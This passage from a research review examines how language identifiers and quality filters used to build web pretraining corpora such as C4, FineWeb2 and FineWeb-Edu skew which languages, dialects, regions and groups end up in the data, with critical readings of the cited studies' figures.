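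An identifier trained only on a Bible in some language has learned the spelling, names and vocabulary of scripture, so it will be better at finding sermons than football forums. As a rough illustration, suppose that a tenth of a language's pages are religious and the rest are social media posts, and that the identifier finds 98.1% of the religious pages and 68.8% of the posts, which are fastText's rates. Religious text then makes up about 14% of the resulting corpus instead of 10%. A score cutoff probably makes this modest skew worse, because unfamiliar text tends to get lower scores even when the label is right. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite FineWeb2's builders for evidence that GlotLID favours religious text when it sorts mixed web data.

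Fedorova and colleagues considered giving OpenLID a catch-all label for languages it doesn't know. Of the roughly 1,900 languages in GlotLID's training data that OpenLID lacked, about 1,500 had only Bible text, which GlotLID's own developers had reported as unreliable. Removing unreliable sources left 366 languages. The researchers dropped the catch-all and recommended adding the better-supported languages under their own labels. About 150 of the 366, including Chechen and Romansh, have more samples than Yiddish, which has the fewest of any language OpenLID already covers.

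Other faults in training data also cause identification errors. The training samples for Yakkha, a language of Nepal written in Devanagari, contained programming code, and van der Goot found that his identifiers often labelled text as Yakkha even when it was in Latin script.

There is some evidence that more varied training text helps language identifiers on web text. Pleias trained CommonLingua on Wikipedia and a wide range of openly licensed material, including scanned documents with recognition errors. GSMA (2026), the mobile operators' association that worked with Pleias on the release, announced in April 2026 that CommonLingua covers 334 languages, 61 of them African. Pleias, which merges equivalent labels when scoring, reports a macro-averaged F1 on CommonLID of 78.8 for CommonLingua, 67.3 for GlotLID and 63.9 for OpenLID-v2.

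These figures can't be compared with those in the first table because the scoring differs. CommonLingua also has far fewer labels than GlotLID, so it has fewer wrong ones to choose from, although OpenLID-v2 has even fewer and did worse than both. CommonLingua's gain may come from its training text, its network design or both. More than a thousand languages that GlotLID covers are missing from CommonLingua, so they don't benefit.

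### Large language models as identifiers

A large language model is trained on far more text than any n-gram identifier, which makes it a plausible tool for language identification. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to name the language of about 15,000 texts drawn from their six test sets, without giving examples or tuning the prompts. The scores are macro-averaged F1, in percent.

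| | 1,351 languages | African languages | 76 widely supported languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 90.0 | 90.6 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5 | 70.3 | 66.6 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4o | 62.0 | 57.3 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 60.4 | 55.1 | 76.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.5 | 43.6 | 81.0 |

GPT-5 nearly matches GlotLID on widely supported languages but is 24 points behind on African languages. The pooled test samples include Bibles and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as well as web text, and GlotLID was trained on Bible text for many of its languages. Its score of 90.6 therefore overestimates how well it handles African web pages, and the gap there could be smaller. The samples are also small, with 15,000 texts spread over 1,351 languages, or about 11 per language.

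The results date from January 2026, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models. GPT-5 scored 9 points higher than GPT-4o on African languages, and newer models may well have closed more of the gap. In June, *CommonLID Update* (Burchell, 2026) announced a public leaderboard with nine systems. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* software lets anyone run a large language model on the same tests, but its documentation gives no scores for newer models. GSMA stated in April that frontier models are roughly 30 points less accurate on African languages than on major world languages, but it did not name the models or the test.

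A model that needs too much compute to run on a whole crawl could still be useful for checking a sample or rechecking pages that are hard for a faster identifier to classify.

### OpenLID-v3 and closely related languages

An average over a hundred languages can hide very poor results for a few that resemble each other. Fedorova and colleagues designed OpenLID-v3, released in February 2026 with 194 language labels, with such similar languages in mind. They merged the labels for the Arabic dialects, for the two Persian varieties, and for Bambara and Dyula, two mutually intelligible West African languages. They also added training text for several languages, including Latin and Latin-script Serbian, and a "not a language" label trained on web noise and random strings of characters, to keep the model from labelling junk as Ligurian.

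The new version looks no better than the old one on general tests. Its F1 fell from 98.1 to 97.7 on FLORES+ and from 96.3 to 96.1 on the Declaration of Human Rights, though it made fewer false positives on both. The difference between the two versions shows up on Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian.

| Test text | Language | OpenLID-v2 precision / recall (%) | OpenLID-v3 precision / recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
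| Tweets | Bosnian | 17 / 90 | 37 / 76 |
| Tweets | Croatian | 85 / 50 | 80 / 55 |
| Tweets | Serbian, Latin script | no label | 100 / 31 |
| Parliamentary speeches | Bosnian | 8 / 58 | 12 / 48 |
| Parliamentary speeches | Croatian | 78 / 80 | 87 / 79 |
| Parliamentary speeches | Serbian, Latin script | no label | 95 / 54 |

The old version put a Bosnian label on 80% of the Twitter users who weren't writing Bosnian, and the new one does so for 23%. But the new version also misses more of the real Bosnian. It finds less than a third of the Serbian users, while the old version found none. The tweets come from only about 120 users, so the exact percentages could easily shift. Fedorova and colleagues didn't test their changes one at a time, but the Serbian gain must depend on the new Serbian training text.

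A sample of real web documents supports this. Among documents that OpenLID-v2 had wrongly labelled as Bosnian or Croatian, a native speaker of Croatian with a background in linguistics found 110 in Serbian. OpenLID-v3 correctly identifies half of them, and GlotLID identifies four. Keeping only text on which both identifiers agree, the rule that discarded 45% of the Venetian samples, also leaves four. These documents are harder to identify than average because OpenLID-v2 mislabelled all of them. Still, the HPLT team used the agreement rule to build HPLT 4.0, the next release of its corpus, so a good deal of Latin-script Serbian may be missing from it.

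For the Scandinavian languages, the change was small and mixed. On noisy Wikipedia sentences, precision for Norwegian Bokmål rose from 92% to 96%, while recall fell from 85% to 83%. GlotLID's recall for Bokmål was 94%, with slightly lower precision. Fedorova and colleagues recommend OpenLID-v3 when precision matters most and GlotLID when recall does, though GlotLID did better on both for the Danish sentences in the same test.

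The noise label, meant for broken code and menus, also removes some informal speech. Fedorova and colleagues looked at 50 sentences from Croatian speeches that had received a label outside the three languages. They found run-on sentences, missing punctuation or very colloquial phrasing in 64% of them, and report that speech of this kind most often gets the noise label. It is unclear how much junk the label keeps out of the Ligurian corpus, because the published test on the languages of Italy compares OpenLID-v3 with GlotLID and not with the version that had the problem.

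An identifier trained only on one group of languages may do better. Fedorova and colleagues advise using one to separate Bokmål from Nynorsk, and Common Crawl highlights work presented in 2026 that distinguished 11 closely related varieties of Nahuatl, a language of Mexico, with about 90.6% accuracy. But a corpus builder has to pick out the group's pages from a crawl before using such an identifier. Fedorova and colleagues tried a similar approach, with a coarse identifier followed by a finer one, and reported negative results.

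## Which English writers the filters remove

The web has so much English text that a corpus builder can discard most of it and still have trillions of words. But the filters may remove some people's English much more often than others'. To check, researchers need to know who wrote each page, and most web pages don't record this.

To study filters, researchers need ones they can run. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now rarely release their filtering code. The filters in these studies therefore come from open corpora and older models such as GPT-3 and Gopher, and companies may now use quite different ones.

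### English from Asia

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where owners introduce themselves, from Common Crawl snapshots taken from 2020 to 2023. They used software to extract each owner's country, occupation and main subject from the about page, and ran ten filters on one other page, chosen at random, from each site.

The software found a country for 6.5 million sites, and 3 million of those were American. In a hand-checked sample of "About" pages, 79% of the sites with a country were from or based in the country their page mentioned most. Assigning sites to the wrong country makes regions look more alike, so the real gaps between them are probably somewhat larger than measured.

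Four of the ten filters were language identifiers: fastText, CLD2, CLD3 and langdetect. Five were quality filters that compare a page with reference text, such as Wikipedia or pages linked from Reddit. The tenth was Gopher's set of rules.

Gopher's rules removed 31% of the pages from Eastern Asian sites and 30% from Southern Asian ones, compared with 26% from Northern Europe and Northern America. Western Europe and Central Asia also lost 26%, so the low rate wasn't limited to English-speaking countries. A site's subject made a much bigger difference. The rules removed 47% of pages from fashion sites and 19% from legal ones. The most common reason for removal was length, since the rules reject pages of fewer than 50 words. A shop's page may have little on it besides pictures and a product name.

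The language identifiers could produce a wider gap. To compare them, the researchers removed each identifier's lowest-scoring pages, about 10% of all pages for fastText and 5% for CLD2. CLD2 removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe.

Some of that gap also comes from subject matter. About 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were in a group whose most typical words were "quality", "equipment" and "production", and the identifiers generally gave this group low scores. Lucy and colleagues therefore ran a regression for every filter except Gopher's rules to estimate how a site's region affects its score when subject, length and type of owner stay the same.

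The table shows the gap in scores between an Asian site and an otherwise similar American one, calculated by adding up the published coefficients. The gap is in standard deviations of each filter's scores, and a minus sign means the Asian site scores lower.

| Filter | Type | Asian site compared with American site |
|---|---|---|
| CLD3 | Language identifier | −0.22 |
| CLD2 | Language identifier | −0.22 |
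| fastText | Language identifier | −0.19 |
| langdetect | Language identifier | −0.10 |
| Wikipedia perplexity | Quality filter | −0.15 |
| Reddit-linked pages | Quality filter | −0.04 |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Quality filter | +0.03 |
| GPT-3-style mix | Quality filter | +0.06 |
| Wikipedia classifier | Quality filter | +0.16 |

All four identifiers give lower scores to English pages from Asia, while the quality filters show no common pattern. Two of the quality filters use only Wikipedia as reference text, yet they show opposite patterns. The perplexity filter behaves more like an identifier, and its average scores for different subjects closely follow fastText's.

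Corpus builders usually give each page a single language score, even if the page contains several languages. Lucy and colleagues found that regions with lower English scores had more paragraphs that the identifiers labelled as other languages. Some of those paragraphs were in English but full of the names of products, people or places. Others were in another language, such as Chinese on Eastern Asian sites, Spanish on Latin American ones and Polish on Eastern European ones.

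An English page from a company in Taiwan may therefore fall below the cutoff because it has a Chinese translation underneath, just as the Welsh concert notice could because of its English sentences.

*AboutMe* probably understates this loss because it includes only pages that fastText had already scored above 0.5 for English, which would have excluded many evenly mixed pages before the test began. The test is otherwise fairly realistic for fastText because its cutoff of 0.68 is close to FineWeb's 0.65.

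A country's wealth doesn't seem to explain the pattern. The researchers found a weak link between a country's economic output and its scores on three filters, but the link disappeared when they left out China, which has a very large economy and low scores.

### School newspapers and occupations

Gururangan, Card and colleagues looked at differences within the United States in an earlier study, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 high school newspapers. School newspapers are all roughly the same kind of publication, and public records describe each school and the area around it.

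The classifier scores each article from 0 to 100%, the estimated chance that it is "high quality". Average scores were higher for larger schools and for schools in urban, wealthy and well-educated areas. With the other factors held constant, scores were 1 percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher.

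These effects are small individually, but they add up. For example, one school might be in an entirely urban county, where 60% of the adults nearby have degrees, and another in an entirely rural county, where 20% do. If homes near the urban school cost four times as much, the published coefficients put it about 11 points ahead, and 7 of those points are because it is urban.

The researchers' regression explains only 14% of the variation between schools, and it doesn't control for the articles' topic or length, although both have a large effect on the score. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and doubling the length added 9 points. If rural papers print shorter articles or more school announcements, that could explain part of their disadvantage.

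OpenAI used quality scores to sample pages for GPT-3, so a low score reduced a page's chance of being included but didn't always exclude it.

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the scores with other judgments of quality. Articles from unreliable news sources scored about as well as articles from reliable ones. Among 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the score depended far more on the exam question than on the essay's grade. Essays about advertising scored very well, while essays about travelling in groups, which tended to draw on personal experience, scored badly. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

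The filter mostly measures how much a text resembles the reference collection, so it removes pages by people in some occupations more often than others. In *AboutMe*, the classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages put 34% of software engineers' pages in its top tenth and 31% of home inspectors' pages in its bottom tenth. The classifier trained on Wikipedia put 33% of sopranos' pages in its top tenth and 21% of wedding planners' pages in its bottom tenth.

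Writing by people in less prestigious jobs scored slightly lower on all five quality filters that use reference text, with correlations of about 0.2 between job prestige and score. The prestige ratings come from an American survey and may not hold elsewhere.

Gopher's rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages, and the other filters also tended to give individuals higher scores. Lucy and colleagues had expected the filters to favour organisations, which can pay people to edit their pages. However, organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. Individuals' pages still fared better under most filters when the researchers compared sites on the same subject.

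### African American Language

African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar, spoken by many African Americans. In "He be driving", for example, *be* marks something he does regularly, and "He at home" leaves out *is*. An identifier or quality filter trained on standard written English may give such sentences a low score.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) that C4's blocklist removed a disproportionate amount of African American Language. Later researchers also cite their audit of C4 as evidence that the list removes harmless text by gay writers and sex educators.

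In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier trained on tweets to count documents in African American Language in C4, with and without the blocklist.

| | All documents | Documents labelled African American Language |
|---|---|---|
| C4 without the blocklist | 395 million | 447,032 |
| C4 with the blocklist | 365 million | 280,604 |
| Share removed | 8% | 37% |

By this count, the blocklist removed documents in African American Language almost five times as often as documents in general. Leaving out *is* or *are* was the most common grammatical feature before filtering but was much less common afterwards. Deas and colleagues suggest that filtering may therefore affect some speakers, such as those from the South or the working class, more than others.

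Model-based filters can have a similar effect. The same researchers took equal numbers of documents in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, their term for the variety associated with white Americans, from the lightly filtered corpus RedPajama-v2. Of the 16 filters they ran on these documents, 13 were more likely to remove those in African American Language.

| Type of filter | Result |
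|---|---|
| Language identifier (fastText) | Lower scores for African American Language |
| Toxicity classifier (from the Dolma corpus) | Lower scores for African American Language |
| Quality filters, including perplexity and language-model ratings | Lower scores from most, with three exceptions |

Two of the exceptions use Wikipedia as an example of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia is largely in White Mainstream English. The result for the identifier agrees with earlier evidence from social media in Blodgett and O'Connor's *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017).

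These comparisons have a serious flaw, because the classifier that picked out African American Language was often wrong. Three native speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics checked 1,054 texts from C4. They found features of African American Language in 45% of the texts that the classifier had scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those it had scored above 0.9. Many of the other high-scoring texts were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne.

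For the 16-filter test, the researchers used only documents with scores of at least 0.8. In C4, fewer than a third of such documents had features of African American Language. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the sample lacked those features, and some of it was probably junk that a filter should remove. The sampled documents were also about a third shorter on average than those in White Mainstream English, and many filters give shorter texts lower scores.

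Deas and colleagues ran a second test on hip hop lyrics, tweets and transcripts of natural conversations. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the transcripts than the lyrics or the tweets. The transcripts are a much better sample of everyday African American Language, but the test had no matching conversations in White Mainstream English, so it can't show whether the filters treat the two varieties differently.

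The existence of a bias is better supported than any estimate of its size. When a separate program was used to detect 17 grammatical features, all 17 were less frequent after blocklist filtering. Rap lyrics and lists of artists can't easily explain this decrease, although lyrics do use some of the same grammar. The 37% figure could still be far from the true rate for ordinary writing.

The annotators thought that native speakers were unlikely to have written 51% of the texts with features of African American Language that remained in C4. Most of these didn't seem to be written by a person, and others were company social media posts imitating the way young Black people talk online. Filtering therefore changes who represents African American Language in a corpus as well as how much of it there is.

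The classifier labelled 0.03% of documents in a sample of FineWeb as African American Language, but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the most strictly filtered dataset. Much of that drop may come from removing lyrics and other entertainment. FineWeb-Edu was filtered for educational value, which would have excluded much everyday conversation in any variety of English.

### Text about women and minorities

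A filter can also remove text about a group, whoever wrote it. For example, a blocklist can remove a page on sex education even when it is written in standard English.

Stranisci and Hardmeier measured this by looking for named people in five samples of English pages from an August 2024 snapshot. They looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. Their "post-colonial" group includes people from former colonies and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. Each sample had about 128,000 mentions. The table shows the percentage that five of the seven filters removed.

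| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to Reddit-linked pages | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

C4's blocklist removed mentions of women almost twice as often as mentions of men. Among Western women, the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed pornographic actors more often than any other occupation, though it wasn't among the most common occupations for these women in the unfiltered sample. Much of the difference therefore comes from the blocklist removing pornography, as intended.

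The lists also catch words with ordinary meanings. One of the five most common matches for C4's list was "dick", which is also a man's name. The most common matches for the Hatebase list, which is meant to find hate speech, included "married to".

The two quality filters removed many more mentions, and they removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women. Men could therefore lose more text when all the filters are counted together. The researchers didn't compare mentions in pages on the same subject, so the pages' subjects could explain the difference.

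Neither quality filter was much use for removing offensive text. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences but 90.5% of those that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. The filter based on Reddit-linked pages kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of the flagged ones.

These figures probably understate the blocklist's effect in practice. Stranisci and Hardmeier removed only the sentence containing a forbidden word, so a long article about a politician with one such word would lose a single sentence in their experiment, whereas C4 would exclude the whole article.

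### Do people agree with the filters?

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* that filters flag mentions of marginalised groups too often, and that people would keep 88.5% of the text the filters flag. They tested four filters, including C4's blocklist, and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers for harmful content.

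The blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of sentences about women, 47.3% of those about men, and 99.3% of those about Central Americans.

These rates are far higher than the 1.6% to 4.2% in the earlier study because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. A high rate means that the blocklist flagged a large share of those sentences for a given group. It doesn't measure how often the filters flag that group's sentences overall.

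Suppose that 10,000 sentences mention group A and another 10,000 mention group B. The filters flag 100 of the sentences that mention group A, 77 of them because of the blocklist, and 200 of those that mention group B, 97 of them because of the blocklist. The blocklist accounts for 77% of the flagged sentences for group A and 48.5% for group B, even though group B loses twice as many sentences.

The result for women is still believable because Stranisci and Hardmeier found a gap in the same direction without first selecting flagged sentences. There is no such check for transgender people or Central Americans. The pattern also depends heavily on C4's blocklist. Among flagged sentences, the Hatebase list and Dolma's classifier both flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones (3.5% against 5.7% for Hatebase, and 20.5% against 23.0% for Dolma).

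The regional samples are small. Only 9,975 sentences mentioned any of the 17 regions, and the percentages for Eastern Europe are all consistent with a sample of just 63. The Central American figure is also suspicious because a blocklist of sexual words flags 99.3% of the sentences while Hatebase flags 0.2%, so many of them may come from the same sort of adult page. The confidence intervals treat every sentence as independent, so they would be too narrow if one site supplied many of the sentences.

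The 88.5% figure comes from 500 sentences that two linguistics undergraduates read. They agreed on 85% of their decisions, but would often have agreed by chance because both chose to keep most sentences. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46.

The researchers also oversampled sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. That makes sense for studying disagreements, but it makes the sample unrepresentative of flagged text as a whole. Sentences that both kinds of system flag are probably the clearest cases for removal, and if the sample had too few of them, 88.5% is too high.

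The annotators' standards matter as well. For example, they recommended keeping an advert for "call girls in Hyderabad" that the guardrails had flagged. One annotator explained that sex workers could feel unrepresented without it. A corpus builder could reasonably decide that such adverts are spam, whatever they think of sex workers.

The annotations indicate that these filters flag a lot of text that some readers consider harmless. Dolma's classifier, for example, flagged a sentence about doctors scraping a wart to examine it. The filters also miss unwanted text, such as an advert for webcam sex shows that got past all four. A larger group of annotators and a random sample of flagged text would give a better estimate of how much of it is worth keeping.

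### What benchmark gains can justify

Developers can reply that filters improve models, as C4's punctuation rule did on HellaSwag. A difference in removal rates between two groups isn't enough to show that a filter does more harm than good.

But a benchmark can detect a loss only if it tests something that depends on the missing text. Deas and colleagues point out that HellaSwag draws on video captions and MMLU, another common benchmark, on academic exams. Neither is likely to contain much African American Language, so a developer could remove all of it from a corpus without lowering these scores. The scores might even rise slightly if the filter also removed junk.

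Stricter filtering does not always help, either. Gao (2021), cited by Gururangan and colleagues, found that aggressive use of a GPT-3-style filter made models worse at later tasks. Longpre and colleagues (2024), whose work Stranisci and Hardmeier discuss, found that models trained without toxic text were worse at recognising it. Developers can also sometimes choose between filters that have similar benefits but differ in how much text they remove, as FineWeb's builders did when they replaced C4's punctuation rule.

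Lucy and colleagues note that some authors would rather not have their work used for training at all, so some writers may not want their filtered text restored. Deas and colleagues cite Finch and colleagues (2025), who found that African American users preferred chatbots that write in White Mainstream English. A chatbot still needs to understand users who write in African American Language, so it may need to train on examples of it, even if it seldom writes that way.

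The remedy depends on why the text was removed. For a page in English and Chinese, a corpus builder could identify the language of each paragraph and keep the English ones, without changing its quality standards. If a classifier removes home inspectors' pages because they don't resemble Wikipedia, the builder would have to choose different reference text, and someone would have to decide how much writing about home inspections a language model needs.

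## What quality filters do to languages other than English

Developers wrote most of the common filtering rules for English. The rules depend on how long English words are, which words are common and where sentences end, so a corpus builder who runs them unchanged on another language can throw away ordinary text. For FineWeb2, Hugging Face automatically fitted the rules to more than a thousand languages. Other groups have gone further and adapted English quality classifiers.

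### English rules in other languages

Gopher's rules reject a page if its words are typically shorter than 3 characters or longer than 10. Most Chinese words have one or two characters, so this rule would reject nearly every page of normal Chinese. Thai is close to the lower limit. *Mangosteen* (2025), which describes an open Thai corpus, reports that most documents have a median word length of 3 or 4 characters.

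Thai, Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so even counting words is difficult. A program that splits text at spaces would treat a whole Thai phrase as one long word. A full page could then fail both the limit on word length and Gopher's minimum of 50 words. FineWeb2 uses word splitters that avoid this, but when it borrows a splitter from a related language, the splitter's mistakes affect every rule that counts words.

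C4 removes lines that don't end in punctuation. This rule fails in Thai because Thai writers don't normally end a sentence with a full stop. The *Mangosteen* pipeline therefore leaves it out.

Gopher's filter also requires a document to contain at least two stop words, which are very common words such as "the". Translating the English list wouldn't work well, since German, for example, has several words for "the", including *der*, *die* and *das*. Penedo and colleagues instead listed every word above a set frequency in each language's Wikipedia.

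The stop-word rule at first failed for Dagbani, a language of Ghana with about a million native speakers. The language identifier labeled 2 terabytes of text as Dagbani, more than the finished corpus has in Spanish. Most of this text was English and German, but the rule removed very little of it. The Dagbani Wikipedia contained English articles that editors had copied over to translate later, so English words had ended up on the Dagbani stop-word list. After the researchers cleaned the Wikipedia text and made a new list, the rule removed more than 99% of the text labeled Dagbani.

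### Thresholds for each language

FineWeb2 sets its cutoff for language identification at one standard deviation below a language's median score, within limits of 0.3 and 0.9. To test this rule, Penedo and colleagues trained models on text kept at different cutoffs in nine languages. The resulting cutoff fell in the best-scoring range for seven of them, but not for Chinese or Hindi. The Hindi cutoff of 0.68 removes a little over 20% of the text, whereas the models did best with 5% to 10% removed. However, the difference in benchmark scores was half a point or less. For Thai, the best cutoff beat no cutoff by 0.1 points. Differences this small are weak evidence for how much text a corpus builder should discard.

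The researchers then compared four ways to convert an English filter's threshold for use in another language.

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Standard deviations | If the English threshold is two standard deviations above the English average, go two above this language's average |
| Same share | Remove the same share of text as the English threshold removes in English |
| Fixed tail | Remove the most extreme 10% of a reference text |
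| Ratio of medians | If this language's median is 1.5 times the English one, multiply the English threshold by 1.5 |

They trained 207 models to compare these methods with the original English thresholds and with no filtering. They trained none with the English thresholds for two of the three groups of rules, because they had excluded any method under which a single rule would remove over 75% of the text in some language, or under which the rules would remove nothing. For the third group, which catches repetition, the English thresholds had an average rank of 4.2 across the nine languages, compared with 6.2 for no filtering and 2.2 for the best method.

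No method of setting thresholds performed best in every case, so FineWeb2 uses a different one for each group of rules. For repetition, it sets thresholds by standard deviations in web text. For FineWeb's rules on punctuation and line length, it uses fixed-tail thresholds, and for Gopher's quality rules, it uses thresholds that exclude the same share of text as in English. Both of these methods use Wikipedia as the reference text, or GlotLID's training data if the language has no Wikipedia. Each fixed-tail threshold excludes only a tenth of Wikipedia, but FineWeb's rules removed 40% of web text on average with these thresholds. The Wikipedia-based thresholds still measure Turkish web pages against a Turkish encyclopedia, though no longer against English text.

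### Wordlists and checks by native speakers

Better thresholds don't solve the problem that an identifier's rare mistakes can swamp a small language. FineWeb2 therefore has a final wordlist filter for small languages, based on the earlier work by Caswell and colleagues. It gives each word $t$ an "affinity" to each language $\ell$:

$$\text{affinity}(t,\ell) = \frac{f_{t,\ell}}{\sum_k f_{t,k}}$$

Here $f_{t,\ell}$ is the number of times the word occurs in GlotLID's training text for that language. Words with an affinity above 0.85 go on the list, and a document passes if it contains at least one of them. In samples of up to 10,000 documents per language, more than 10% of the documents failed in about a third of the 1,900 languages. The researchers applied the filter only to those languages.

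The formula uses raw counts, which puts languages with little training text at a disadvantage. Suppose a word appears 100 times in 10,000 words of a small language and 50 times in 10 million words of English. It is 2,000 times as frequent in the small language, but its affinity is only 67%, so it is left off the list.

The list for Nigerian Pidgin was too short, so the filter removed real Pidgin. Penedo and colleagues therefore also kept documents whose web address contained a clue such as "pidgin", "naija" or ".ng". This brought back football news from manutdinpidgin.com.

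Native speakers then labelled 2,000 random documents in each of three languages. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

| | Gilaki | Bavarian | Moroccan Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents really in the language | 42 | 1,389 | 35 |
| Precision before filtering | 2.1% | 69.5% | 1.8% |
| Documents kept by the filter | 147 | 1,431 | 749 |
| Of these, really in the language | 40 | 1,358 | 31 |
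| Precision after filtering | 27.2% | 94.9% | 4.1% |
| Recall | 95.2% | 97.8% | 88.6% |

The filter works well for Bavarian. For Gilaki, a language of northern Iran related to Persian, it removed about 1,850 documents that were not in Gilaki and only two that were, but almost three quarters of the remaining documents were still not in Gilaki.

It barely helped with Moroccan Arabic, which Penedo and colleagues attribute to the identifier's training data covering the dialect poorly. FineWeb2 lists almost 2.4 million documents as Moroccan Arabic, but if the sample is representative, only about 98,000 of them are.

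The high recall figures cover only documents that GlotLID had already labelled as the right language, so they exclude any Gilaki page it labelled as Persian. The Gilaki and Moroccan figures are also based on small samples of 42 and 35 documents.

A corpus can be in the right language and still be very narrow. FineWeb2 has 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 1,320 of them (about 70%) more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. Most of this is Bible text. The count uses a list of well-known domains, so it misses scripture on other sites. Penedo and colleagues attribute the pattern to both the shortage of other text online and the language identifier's reliance on Bible text. A model may learn much of a language's grammar from a translated Bible but will learn little about its speakers' lives.

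### Classifiers adapted from English

To make FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had a large language model rate sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to predict these ratings for the rest of the corpus. Other groups have since adapted the method. However, "educational value" may not be quite what such classifiers measure. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rephrasing a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score enough to get it into the training data.

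Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, applied the method to the Romanian part of FineWeb2. To choose a language model to do the rating, they compared several on 100 texts. Half were Romanian web pages, and half were FineWeb-Edu pages translated into Romanian, which kept the scores the English classifier had given them. The English classifier therefore influenced the choice of model. They chose Google's Gemma 3, had it rate over a million texts, and trained a small classifier on the ratings.

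The researchers' filter keeps only texts that score at least 3.5. That leaves 3.9 million documents, about 7% of the Romanian documents in FineWeb2. They continued training Llama 2, an older model from Meta, on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered text. The model trained on filtered text did better on Romanian translations of MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions. However, they trained each model only once, and none of the three tests was originally written in Romanian.

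Negoiță and colleagues looked for bias by comparing the topics of filtered Romanian and English text. The Romanian text had less science, maths and technology, and more finance and food. Food had made up a similar share of both corpora before filtering, but the Romanian filter increased its share and the English one reduced it. The same definition of educational value can therefore favour different subjects in different languages. Part of the difference may arise because the researchers used a different topic classifier for each language.

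This check can't detect changes within a topic, such as a shift from family recipes to textbook nutrition. The filter also removed most texts at preschool and primary-school level, which may have included children's stories and simple everyday writing.

In Arabic, too, a strict educational filter gave good results. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports that an educational classifier kept 136.9 billion words and a fastText classifier kept 170.6 billion. Both gave higher accuracy than deduplication alone, and the educational classifier gave the highest.

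Labelling text separately in every language is expensive. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* by translating about 5 million documents from 100 languages into English and scoring the translations with existing English classifiers. They then trained a small network to predict each score from the original text. The network takes its input from a multilingual model that represents texts with similar meanings by similar numbers, so it can also score text in languages that were not in its training data.

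The researchers kept the top 10% of the text in each language and trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The smallest model's average benchmark score rose from 38.5% without the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier to 41.4% with it. The largest model's score rose only from 52.9% to 53.2%, but that model was trained on the filtered text only at the end, after it had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens.

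Sabolčec and colleagues also tested whether the adaptation weakened models' regional and cultural knowledge. They used INCLUDE, a set of local exam questions, and the easy part of CulturalBench, which asks about customs in different countries. For comparison, they used an existing classifier trained on examples in many languages, from *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* by Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026). The table gives average accuracy in percent.

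| Classifier used to filter the text | INCLUDE, four languages | CulturalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Turki and colleagues' multilingual classifier | 35.3 | 61.4 |
| Adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier | 36.0 | 61.6 |
| Adapted classifier trained only on English | 35.3 | 59.3 |

Sabolčec and colleagues conclude that the adaptation doesn't inherently introduce bias, provided that the English classifier and the multilingual model are unbiased. But the main worry is that the English classifier already gives higher scores to certain kinds of writing, and their condition assumes that it doesn't. They compare the filters with one another and include no model trained on ordinary FineWeb2 text, so the comparison would miss any bias that the filters share.

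The main results include such a model for INCLUDE, and they show no loss. With the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier, the score rose from 28.2% to 29.1% at the smallest size and from 38.0% to 38.2% at the largest. The comparison covered Chinese, Japanese, French and Portuguese, all of which have plenty of web text. There is no equivalent for CulturalBench, and its samples for single countries are small. Brazil's scores of 36% and 40% would fit a test with 25 Brazilian questions, in which case the difference would be one question.

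For smaller languages, the researchers checked the classifier's scores instead of training models. The classifier gave lower scores to text in languages missing from its training data, but it still scored artificial encyclopedia articles above ordinary web pages. Keeping the top 10% of each language avoids most of the harm from a general drop in scores, because the ranking within each language stays the same. A single cutoff for all languages would remove far more text from those the classifier wasn't trained on.

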